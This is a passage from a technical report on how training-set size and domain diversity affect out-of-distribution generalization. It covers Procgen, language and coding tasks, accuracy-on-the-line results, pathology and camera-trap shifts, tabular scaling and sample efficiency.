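Video games come closest to the theoretical case of unlimited samples. A reinforcement learning agent plays a level, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour, and it can replay that level as often as the researchers' resources allow. Each frame is a sample, and each level is a domain.

The early standard test was CoinRun, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent must cross a platform level, avoiding obstacles, to reach a coin at the far end. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of levels is effectively endless. Agents trained on small sets of levels learned those levels well but did much worse on new ones. The gap was still noticeable with 16,000 training levels, and agents trained on an unlimited supply performed best.

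*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, which applies the same approach to 16 games. It recommends training on 500 levels because that is near the point where agents start to do well on new levels. Its baseline agents trained for 200 million steps, or about 400,000 per level. In CoinRun, where an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, that amounts to at least 400 attempts per level. The agents still overfitted badly in most of the games. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes an easier version of the protocol, with 200 levels and 25 million steps, or 125,000 per level. In that version, performance gaps between training and test levels appear in every game.

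Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. The total number of training steps stayed the same, so each level got about 20,000 steps, a twentieth of what each got in a set of 500. The agents did better on new levels despite far less practice on each training level. In many of the games, performance on the training levels also improved once the set was large enough, possibly because levels vary in difficulty and easy ones prepare the agent for harder ones.

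These results are strong evidence that a large n cannot replace a large E, but the setting is favourable because the training and test levels come from the same generator, which matches the two-stage sampling assumption exactly. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks Procgen as the easiest benchmark it used because the agent's body and the objects stay the same, and only colours and layouts change. More levels from a generator can't help an agent learn about anything the generator never varies, such as the coin's position, which is always at the far right.

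### Language tasks and coding problems

Training a language model involves a similar choice between more examples of each task and more tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), an influential early test, collected 1,616 tasks with written instructions. It trained models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 others, all of types missing from training. Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, while more than about 64 examples per task added little. The models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so the examples mostly had to teach them to follow instructions rather than the language itself.

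*LICOA* (2026) also varied samples and domains separately, but its choice of test makes their effects harder to distinguish. It trained an augmented-reality system that follows instructions about where to place things. One arm kept 150 tasks and raised the number of training episodes per task from 5 to 45, and the other raised the number of tasks from 10 to 150. Both changes substantially improved predictions. However, the test always covered all 150 tasks, so 93% of them were new to the model trained on 10 tasks and none were new to the model trained on 150. The second arm therefore measures the benefit of covering the test tasks in training, not performance on unseen tasks.

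*LICOA* also gave every model 30,000 training updates. Models with less data therefore saw each example more often, and the paper warns that its results can't separate the effect of data quantity from that of reuse. Lin and colleagues addressed this by training longer on larger datasets, but that adds computation along with data, so no choice of training length fully isolates the effect of data quantity.

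*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 20,000 programming problems of one type with training on 5,000 from each of four types. The single type asked the model to write a program that matches given inputs and outputs. The other three asked it to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or find an input that makes a test fail. The mixture gave significantly better results on mathematics, which was absent from both training sets. On coding, the model trained on the mixture was slightly less likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts.

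Adding more problems of the usual kind helped much less. Sancaktar and colleagues found that training on 81,000 real coding problems instead of 25,000 brought little improvement, and performance levelled off early in both cases. When they compared types, they tested only one of the four on its own, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from having four types or from one of the three added types being especially useful.

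### Driving at night helps in town

With only a few domains, the choice of domains can matter as much as their number. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies in a simulator built from real recordings. They described each condition by its scene, season, weather, time of day and the other road users present. One policy trained only on rural summer days in dry weather with cars. A second also trained on rural summer nights, and a third added urban summer days. The table gives the percentage of successful drives in some of the test conditions.

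| Test condition | One training condition | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer day (in all training sets) | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Urban summer day | 60.6 | 70.1 | in training |
| Urban summer day, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Rural summer night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Rural autumn day, animals | 99.2 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Rural spring day, animals | 99.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Rural winter day, snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

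Adding night driving to the training data helped most in town by day, where success rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. This is surprising because the added driving was neither urban nor in daylight. Perhaps a policy trained in the dark relies less on details of how a rural road looks in the sun, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Success fell by a few points in several other conditions, including rural nights with animals, which closely resembles the added condition. Training in town by day then raised success in urban rain from 78.7% to 93.1%, as expected once the training data included towns.

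Mallak and Maalouf aimed to vary the training conditions while keeping the total amount of data constant. If they did so in this comparison, each condition supplied less data as more conditions were added, which could explain some of the small losses. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity must compromise to fit several conditions at once. The design can't distinguish between these two explanations.

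They also report that average OOD success rose by 11.8 points, from 45.4% with 5 recorded drives to 57.2% with 14, but the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. Five summer drives gave 52.4%, so 7 of the 11.8 points came from the change of season and 4.8 from nearly tripling the number of summer drives. A single autumn drive gave 51.5%, more than five spring drives. The 4.8-point gain is evidence against the strong form of the claim, although drives may follow different roads, which would make each one a little like a new domain.

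### Where do extra samples stop helping?

The saturation points vary widely, partly because the units do.

| Study | More samples per domain | More domains |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Little gain beyond about 50 demonstrations per pair | Gains up to 32 pairs, the most tested |
| *Super-NaturalInstructions* | Little gain beyond about 64 examples per task | Gains up to 757 tasks |
| *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* | 400,000 steps per level still left large gaps with 500 levels | Gains up to about 10,000 levels in some games |
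| Sancaktar and colleagues | Little gain from 25,000 to 81,000 real problems | Gains on mathematics from one type to four |
| Mallak and Maalouf | Still a gain from 5 to 14 drives | Mixed results from one condition to three |

The similarity between 50 demonstrations and 64 examples is probably a coincidence. A demonstration is a whole sequence of images and movements, while an example in a language task may be a sentence or two. Both figures also come from models that had already been trained extensively, and a model without that training would presumably need more.

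The saturation point can also fall as domains are added, so that each domain needs fewer samples. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with new objects in one room, policies trained on 8 objects scored 0.51 on pouring with about 15 demonstrations per object and 0.81 with about 118. With 32 objects, the scores were 0.92 and 0.94, so 15 demonstrations per object worked nearly as well as 118. *Choose What to Manipulate* likewise found that policies needed fewer demonstrations per object when they trained on more objects. This would be expected if a policy pools what it learns across domains, as in the bounds that shrink with the total En. These results, and the success of *Real2Worlds2Real* with an average of one demonstration per world, are evidence against a fixed minimum for every domain, such as the one in Zheng's formula.

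## Does error on new domains fall, stall or rise as the training set grows?

In the robot experiments, extra demonstrations from the same rooms helped at first but then stopped helping. Image classifiers and models of business data can be tested the same way with far more samples, and the results vary by task. As the training set grows, OOD error can fall with ID error, stay high while ID error falls, or rise. Only the second outcome fits the strong claim that more samples from the same domains leave OOD error unchanged.

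### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* plots OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for more than 3,000 trained models. For many pairs of datasets, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. The line explains 99.7% of the variation for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten categories, and tested on a newly collected set of the same kind. It explains 98.4% for models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lie on the same lines as deep networks.

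The lines are straight only after a *probit* transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It replaces each accuracy with the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Some of the models differed only in how much data they were trained on. Networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the full set, lie on the same line as networks trained on all of it. Four other shifts, including the satellite images, gave the same result. More samples from the same source move a model up the line and lower its OOD error, which directly contradicts the strong form.

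Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published the equation of one such line. ImageNet is a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 categories, and researchers had compared models on the same test photos for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new test photos from the same website and a similar period, followed the original labelling procedure, and re-tested a wide range of models. Every model did worse. In percentages, a good approximation is

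accuracy on the new photos = 1.11 × accuracy on the original photos − 20.2.

Suppose more training photos raise a model's accuracy on the original test from 70% to 80%. The line then predicts a rise from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new photos, so the gap between the two shrinks only from 12.5 points to 11.4. To reach 80% on the new photos, the model would need about 90% on the original test.

### Does the line lead to a floor?

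Extending the ImageNet equation far beyond the models used to fit it would imply an error floor of 9.2%, because a model with perfect accuracy on the original photos would get only 90.8% on the new ones. This floor depends on fitting the line to raw percentages. A line fitted on the probit scale predicts that error on the new photos approaches zero as error on the original photos does.

*Accuracy on the Line* includes a simple theory of why the lines occur. Inputs from two classes form two round clouds of points. In the new domain, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and the clouds also move in a random direction. When the inputs have many dimensions, any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction has a probit-transformed OOD accuracy close to α/γ times its transformed ID accuracy. The random movement hardly matters because, in a space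 with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on.

With α/γ = 0.7, the value in the theory's own simulation, the errors work out as follows.

| ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |

OOD error keeps falling as long as ID error does, but more slowly, so the ratio of OOD to ID error grows from about 2 to about 15. If ambiguous cases keep ID error from falling below 1%, OOD error levels off at 5.2%.

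Whether such a floor supports the weak form depends on whether a better rule exists. In the theory, the new domain is mostly harder because its clouds overlap more, and no rule fixed in advance could do much better. For the ImageNet re-test, however, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the original and the new photos. So a rule that does about equally well on both exists, and the models had not learned it.

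### Effective robustness

When a model does better in a new domain, it may simply be a better model everywhere. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% in distribution and 75% out of distribution, and a second that scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy but loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses 5. To separate the two effects, they defined

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy.

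On Recht and colleagues' line, 80% accuracy on the original photos corresponds to 68.6% on the new ones. A model that scores 80% on the original photos and 70% on the new ones therefore has an effective robustness of 1.4 points. Any model exactly on the line has an effective robustness of zero, regardless of its accuracy.

Taori and colleagues trained models on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet. Larger subsets gave higher accuracy on both ID and OOD photos but no effective robustness. Reducing the number of categories didn't change effective robustness either. So in this case, more samples from the same source lowered OOD error only by lowering ID error.

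Much larger datasets from other sources sometimes did better. Among 204 models, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. But a model trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, about 300 times as much data as the standard models used, had −0.23. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may explain the difference. They also caution that their subset experiments stop at the size of ImageNet, and that effective robustness might start to grow only once ID accuracy is nearly saturated.

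### Gaps that lasted for years

The original measurements of some well-known gaps are now between five and seven years old.

| Test | Measure | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches from a new hospital (Koh and colleagues) | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animal photos from new cameras (Koh and colleagues) | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Satellite images from later years (Koh and colleagues) | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
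| New ImageNet photos, best model on the original test (Recht and colleagues) | Accuracy | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| New CIFAR-10 photos, best model on the original test (Recht and colleagues) | Accuracy | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed animals and false alarms and weights rare and common species equally.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS because they had large gaps, and left out other real shifts that caused little loss in performance. The table therefore shows that such gaps exist, but not how common they are. A gap also does not always measure the effect of the shift, since the new domain may be harder for any model. For the satellite images, they checked this by training a second model on a mixture that included images from the later years. It scored 48.6% in the worst region of those years, so the difficulty of the images did not explain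 the gap. The hospital comparison has no such control, because it tests the same model on different hospitals.

These measurements also use a single training-set size, so OOD error could be high and still falling as the training set grows, as it is on the ImageNet line. A stall requires ID performance to improve while OOD performance does not.

The tumour data come closest to this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. No line fits this scatter, so a better ID score barely predicts better performance at the new hospital. Part of the scatter may come from the test set itself. *Accuracy on the Line* imitated the problem by filling CIFAR-10 with near-copies of a few images, and OOD accuracy varied much more when the near-copies were in the test set than when they were in the training set. The new hospital's patches come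 from about ten slides, and *PRISM* (2026), a test of pathology models on the same data, notes that tumour patches concentrate in two or three slides per hospital. A model's OOD accuracy may therefore depend on how it handles a couple of tumours.

### Have the hospital gaps closed?

The original method still does worse at hospitals outside the training set. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same kind of network from scratch on the three training hospitals. The network scored 96.6% on held-out patches from those hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the two others.

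Newer systems usually start from a *pathology foundation model*, a large network that learns general features from many tissue images before being trained for a particular task. *OpenMidnight* (2026) compares seven of them by giving each patch the label of the most similar labelled patches. In a test named "wilds", which apparently uses the same hospital data, their F1 scores range from 93.1 to 98.0. If those scores come from the unseen hospital, most of the original gap has closed. But the improvement would be weak evidence about the effect of adding patches from the same three hospitals, because the models have learned from a much wider range of tissue.

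Another gap has closed for a related task, finding where in a slide the tumour lies. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) applied a model trained on an earlier collection of slides, without retraining, to 44 tumour slides from other medical centres. The chance that a random tumour patch scored higher than a random healthy patch from the same slide was 95.3% on the earlier collection and 95.5% at the new centres. This is a less strict test than accuracy, because a stain that raised every score in a slide equally would not affect the result.

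Other tests show that the hospital still strongly influences these models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that their features predict the medical centre more accurately than the tissue or cancer type. When a classifier built on these features got the cancer type wrong, it was typically because the image's features resembled those of other cancers from the same centre. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested three foundation models on whole-slide prediction and found that performance declined out of distribution. The gap was larger for predicting gene mutations, a harder task, than for identifying cancer subtypes.

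*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) reports the clearest remaining failure. The task is to choose which of two images shows tissue more like that in a reference image. On a large cancer archive, pathology foundation models chose correctly 63–69% of the time when all three images came from one institution, but only 18–44% of the time when the correct image came from a different institution than the reference. Guessing would give 50%, so the models systematically chose the wrong tissue from the reference image's institution.

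That study also tested multimodal large language models, which are general-purpose chat models that accept images. They kept more of their accuracy across institutions than the pathology models did, but they still performed worse across institutions than within one.

### Have the camera-trap gaps closed?

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when an animal passes. Every photo from one camera has the same background, so a network can learn to associate a particular tree with deer. The WILDS version has over 200 cameras in its training set, far more domains than the hospital data, but still has a gap of 16 points.

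Accuracy at new sites seems to have improved. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Schneider and colleagues in which accuracy dropped from 95.6% at training locations to 68.7% at new ones. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports 90.1% accuracy on 27,678 out-of-distribution images from Africa, with little difference between desert, savanna and woodland. The two studies used different species and images, so the 21-point difference is only a rough indication of progress.

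Some of the gap remains even for the African classifier, which had a macro F1 of 99.1 out of 100 on familiar data and 90.2 on out-of-distribution images. The first score is for photos already cropped to the animal, while the second also depends on a detector finding the animal. But the detector found the animal in 98.4% of images, so missed animals can explain only a small part of the difference.

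*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes a model for British mammals, warns that high ID scores routinely drop when a model is first used at a new site. Large pretrained models still have this problem. *WildIng* (2026) discusses two wildlife models built on CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with text. Models of this kind often perform poorly when they are trained on photos from the Serengeti and tested on photos from the United States.

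### Better at home, worse abroad

For a long time, large comparisons found that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy either rose linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy or showed no pattern. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, starting with the tumour data.

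Teney and colleagues took ten networks that had learned the tumour task from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among the versions of a single network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the researchers also used a method that trains 24 last layers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. With this wider range of models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

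Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, each after the same number of passes, the downward slopes disappeared and the models formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

They found that higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets. One of these was Waterbirds, which has photos of land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the bird. In many training runs, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different times, so a researcher who stopped training at the best ID score would have missed the model with the best OOD accuracy.

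The explanation is the same as for the regression problem in which one input is an effect of the label. A feature that helps in training but misleads elsewhere makes the two goals conflict. However, these experiments vary training time and random seeds, not the number of samples. They show that a trade-off exists, but not that more data makes a model gain accuracy on the training domains and lose it on new ones.

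### How more data can raise OOD error

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of training data in a simulation. Each input has 300 features, only one of which is related to the label, and 20% of the training labels are wrong. As the training set grew, in-distribution accuracy rose and out-of-distribution accuracy fell. With no wrong labels, both rose.

The mechanism has four steps:

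1. The informative feature cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that fits its training data closely has to use irrelevant features to memorise it.
2. A larger training set contains more wrong labels, even if their share stays the same. The model therefore puts weight on more of the irrelevant features.
3. In the training domain, the irrelevant features vary at random around their usual values. Their effects largely cancel out, and the model still gains from a better estimate of the informative feature.
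4. In a new domain the irrelevant features shift. If the shift runs against the model's weights, many small pushes in the same direction can add up to a wrong answer.

Error on a new domain can rise quickly as a model uses more irrelevant features. Suppose the model gives each of these features a weight of 0.1, and an answer changes when together they lower its score by more than 1. In the new domain, each feature independently moves against its weight by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 such features, the score falls by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so about 6% of answers change. With 40 features, the average fall is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.63, so about 94% change. The average fall grows in proportion to the number of features, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general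 bound with this structure.

The fourth step makes the strong assumption that the shift opposes the weights the model learned by memorising noise. Those weights have no particular direction, and there is no natural reason for a new hospital's images to shift against them. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues chose the angle between the shift and the model's weights. The inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy was strongest when the shift directly opposed the weights, and it persisted up to about 45 degrees. Near 90 degrees, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. This fits the theory in *Accuracy on the Line*, which assumes a random direction, because in 300 dimensions a random direction is typically within a few degrees of a right angle to any given one.

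A spurious feature can supply the missing direction, because the label then shifts systematically with it. Sanyal and colleagues tested this by training more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the type of building or land. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 50%. Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the corrupted ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fully memorised the corrupted labels. Stopping training early is therefore one defence, but it requires choosing when to stop.

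### Ten million rows

Both the noise and the correlations in those experiments were largely artificial. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) looked for the same effects in eight real tabular tasks, including predicting delivery times, flight delays, weather and bank fraud. For each task, they trained models on 10,000 rows and kept doubling the training set to about five million, then took a final step to as many as ten million or slightly more. Each set contained the previous one. In seven tasks, the test rows came from a later period than the training rows, and in the eighth they came from a different set of search queries. The researchers measured ID error on other rows from the training period.

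In the main results, OOD error mostly fell as the training set grew, often up to the largest size, with modest but consistent gains. For XGBoost, a widely used method combining many decision trees, going from 10,000 rows to the full set reduced the typical error by 2.5% for cooking times and 3.0% for delivery times. The main exception was the market-forecasting task, where error largely stopped falling at about a million rows.

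Rubachev and colleagues also fitted each curve with a power law plus a constant, which is an estimate of the error floor. For the weather task the exponent is 0.18, so a thousandfold increase in rows removes about 72% of the error above the floor. For delivery times the exponent is only 0.0055, so the fitted curve is nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of rows, and we can't determine from the data where a floor would be, or whether there is one.

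### Who chooses the model?

Those results depended on the choice of *validation set*. Developers usually try many settings and stop training when performance on this separate set stops improving. In the main experiments, the validation rows came from a period between the training and test periods (or, for the search task, from other unfamiliar queries), so they were also out of distribution and closer to the test conditions than the training rows were.

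Rubachev and colleagues then repeated this with validation rows from the training period. The change made little difference for small training sets, but from around a million rows it could make OOD error rise as more training rows were added, even though ID error kept falling. The effect was clearest for simple neural networks predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM, another decision-tree method, mostly showed smaller gains or a milder deterioration.

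A separate experiment with 95,700 neural networks, ranging from about ten thousand to ten million parameters, suggests why. Larger networks did better on ID tests, and their advantage grew with the training set, but about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best OOD performance on most tasks. ID validation therefore favours larger networks as the training set grows, while OOD validation does not. Both sets of results came from the same training runs, so the only difference was which network, settings and stopping point were selected using the validation data.

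The models that improved up to ten million rows had help from a validation set from a later period, which is a small labelled sample from another domain. A developer with only the training domains would not have this data, so the falling curves may not show what more training data alone would achieve.

### Spring rows for a July forecast

In another experiment, Rubachev and colleagues made the shift more severe by restricting the training data. For the weather task, they kept only the latest 10% of the training rows, which cover late spring 2023. They validated on data from June and tested on data from July.

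The full weather set has 13.5 million training rows, so this tenth contains well over a million. But every additional row describes the same few weeks. More rows can improve a model's fit to late spring, but they include no other season, so its predictions for summer still depend on extrapolating from spring patterns.

The experiment compared two uses of the June rows. For a neural network, they were used only to choose its settings and when to stop training. For TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes the training rows as context and predicts without further training, they were added to that context. This helped TabPFN a good deal, especially when there were few spring rows, and more June rows helped more. But as the number of spring rows grew, TabPFN's July error eventually rose. The neural network was more stable and generally kept improving, and using 40,000 June rows instead of 5,000 made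 little difference to it.

One plausible reason is that adding spring rows dilutes the June rows. With 10,000 spring rows, 40,000 June rows make up 80% of the context, but with 640,000 spring rows they make up only 6%. Validation rows keep their influence however large the training set becomes, because they are used to evaluate the result and are not mixed with the training rows.

Similar restrictions had similar effects on the other two tasks. For flight delays, the training rows came only from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and the test flights were from 2024. For cooking times, the training rows came only from the earliest quarter of the original training period.

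### Which form of the claim survives?

An extra training sample lowers in-distribution error by correcting some of the model's mistakes. Its effect on a new domain depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes there, and on whether the correction relies on features that still predict the label in the same way. A better estimate of what a cat looks like corrects mistakes on both old and new photos, so error falls on both. More data from late spring corrects few mistakes in July. Using a regional correlation to memorise a wrong label can remove an error on the training data but cause mistakes elsewhere.

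One training set can have all three effects at once, and their balance can change as the set grows. Early on, a model has a lot to learn that applies across domains. Once it has learned most of that, the remaining ID error is more likely to involve noise or quirks of the training domains, and reducing it further may raise error on new ones. This would explain why the tabular tasks diverged only after about a million rows, and why the versions of a single tumour network improved at the new hospital before they got worse.

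The strong form is therefore false as a general rule. It can be roughly true for a particular task and range of sizes, such as the market-forecasting task beyond a million rows, but image classifiers and most of the tabular tasks contradict it. The weak form is more accurate but needs two corrections. First, a persistent gap between ID and OOD error is not enough to establish an error floor, because some curves fall over the whole measured range without any sign of one. Second, where error falls and then rises again, as in the original Coloured MNIST, the error floor is not the lowest error the learner reaches along the way.

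The developer of the tumour detector should therefore use a hospital left out of training to choose between models, as well as to estimate how well a rule transfers.

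## Are sample-efficient learners more robust to shift?

This report has so far treated sample efficiency and robustness as separate properties. An efficient learner reaches the same rule as ERM with less data, and that rule determines its error in a new domain. Some researchers think the two are the same property. If so, reducing the number of samples a learner needs also makes it more robust, and the argument from unlimited data is incomplete.

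### Gaps and edges

A comment on *The bitter lesson is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls sample efficiency "another way of framing robust off-distribution behavior". It argues that every learner has to fill the gaps between its data points. A learner that needs fewer samples can fill wider gaps, so it should also extrapolate further beyond the outermost points before it goes wrong.

A simple model supports this. Suppose a learner has to predict a quantity that changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Each training sample then determines the quantity to within ε for every input closer than ε/L. If the learner can safely assume that the quantity changes at most half as fast, it can space its samples twice as far apart and predict twice as far beyond its data with the same accuracy. The same assumption therefore improves both sample efficiency and robustness.

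In this model, a large gain in sample efficiency gives only a small gain in reach. With ten-dimensional inputs, doubling the spacing reduces the number of samples by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, but the learner gets only twice as far past the edge. Adding samples inside the training region narrows the gaps between them but doesn't move the edge. The assumption about L also has to hold beyond the edge, where there are no training samples to test it. Some shifts don't involve distance at all. In Coloured MNIST, for example, the training and test images are the same red and green digits, but the relationship between colour and label changes.

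The post describes translating Korean songs with almost no knowledge of Korean. Its author looked up words in Google Translate, worked out the rest from what a singer would plausibly want to say, and judged the results far better than Google Translate's translations. This is a good example of learning from little data, but the skill came from years of experience with songs and people.

The comment also mentions AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, as a learner with unbounded sample efficiency because it needs no outside examples. But AlphaZero can generate unlimited positions from the rules of the game, and there are no comparable rules for generating labelled slides from hospitals that nobody has visited. The commenter concedes that the analogy is incomplete.

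### Why do people need so few examples?

People seem to be both sample-efficient and robust to shift. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, and called human robustness "staggering".

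Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second will have the better career, and Sutskever said that current models are like the first student, only more so.

The comparison is persuasive, but the students differ in more than hours of practice. Stopping the first student after 100 hours would not give them the second student's talent. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered only that such people have "it".

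There is no agreement on what "it" consists of. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, but doubts that this explains mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He suggests that people may have a better learning algorithm. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, puts more weight on what learners already know, and cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. They disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster. People had finished the original in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 for the disguised version. A curiosity-driven learning program, tested on a smaller related game, was largely unaffected by most of these changes because it had never used such knowledge.

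In that experiment, the more efficient learner's performance dropped more under the shift. People learn new games quickly because most games resemble the world they know, and this advantage shrinks when a game doesn't.

In the replies, the researcher Steven Byrnes disputes part of the post's account. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm could take 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours, so prior experience cannot be the whole difference. Byrnes adds that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else, despite far less sensory data. The dispute is still open, but either way, the human case shows only that one learner can be both sample-efficient and robust to shift, not that improving one property improves the other.

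### The same rule sooner, or a different rule

Suppose the developer of the tumour detector halves the number of patches it needs. If the new learner only makes better use of each patch, it reaches the same rule with fewer patches, and the argument from unlimited data applies in full.

The detector might instead need fewer examples because of better assumptions. The developer could pretrain the network on unlabelled slides from hundreds of other hospitals, or allow only sparse rules. The detector may then learn a different rule, in which case the argument from unlimited data no longer determines its error at a fourth hospital. That error could be lower, as the sparsity theorem guarantees when the relevant features keep their distribution, or higher if the assumptions favour something like the green texture behind the cows.

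Better assumptions do not always change what the learner eventually concludes, though. Suppose a learner on the original Coloured MNIST weighs two hypotheses, that the label matches the shape 75% of the time and that it matches the colour 85% of the time. It starts out a million times more confident in shape. On average, each pooled training image multiplies the odds in favour of colour by about 1.15, so the odds are even after roughly 100 images.

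Such a preference only delays the learner's adoption of the colour rule. With unlimited data, it makes a lasting difference only if the competing rules are equally accurate in the training domains, or if the learner excludes the wrong rule entirely. The delay can still help when the training set is limited, because training may end before the data outweigh the preference.

### Eight comparisons in language tasks

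*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) predicts that, within a fixed task such as classifying ImageNet photos, more efficient systems should lose less performance under shift. It suggests that a correlation below 0.2 between efficiency and robustness, across at least 50 trained models, would undermine the idea. Its definition of efficiency covers more than the number of samples a system needs, so the most direct evidence comes from an earlier study.

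Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, asked whether a language model trained on fewer examples does better out of distribution than one that reaches the same ID performance with more. There is good reason to expect so, because a model that never sees the word "cat" in training cannot learn a coincidental link between that word and a label.

The experiments used 14 datasets covering three tasks. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In sentiment analysis, it classifies a review as positive or negative. In extractive question answering, it finds the answer to a question within a passage.

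They also tried three ways to make a model more sample-efficient. They phrased the task as a natural-language prompt during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. They used larger pretrained models, comparing five sizes of BERT. And they pretrained on more text, comparing versions of RoBERTa trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (word fragments).

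Two models rarely have the same ID performance, so Liu and colleagues trained each model on subsets of many sizes and interpolated between the results. This gave them two curves per model. The first plots ID performance against the number of training examples, and a higher curve means more sample efficiency. The second plots OOD performance against ID performance, and a higher curve means more effective robustness.

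All eight combinations they tested improved sample efficiency. The table shows whether average effective robustness improved too.

| Change to the model | Language inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts during fine-tuning | Yes, with few examples | Yes, with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger pretrained model | No | Yes | No |
| More pretraining text | Yes | Yes | No |

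Prompts helped only while training data were scarce, as expected of a preference that data can outweigh. Their advantage in both efficiency and robustness had essentially disappeared by about 1,000 examples for language inference and 130 for sentiment.

*Zero-shot* models, which saw no labelled examples, were no more robust for their level of ID performance than models fine-tuned with prompts, and were sometimes less robust. If exposure to the training domain were the main problem, the zero-shot models should have been the most robust.

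Results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages do not show. Prompts made models more efficient at learning from one inference dataset, MultiNLI, but no more robust on another, SNLI. More pretraining text did not change average robustness in question answering but improved it on biomedical questions.

In one experiment, however, the more sample-efficient models were less robust. Liu and colleagues trained BERT models on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on whole reviews. Larger models were more sample-efficient and had higher ID accuracy, but they were no more accurate on the whole reviews. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, since a larger model still has not been trained to classify texts several paragraphs long.

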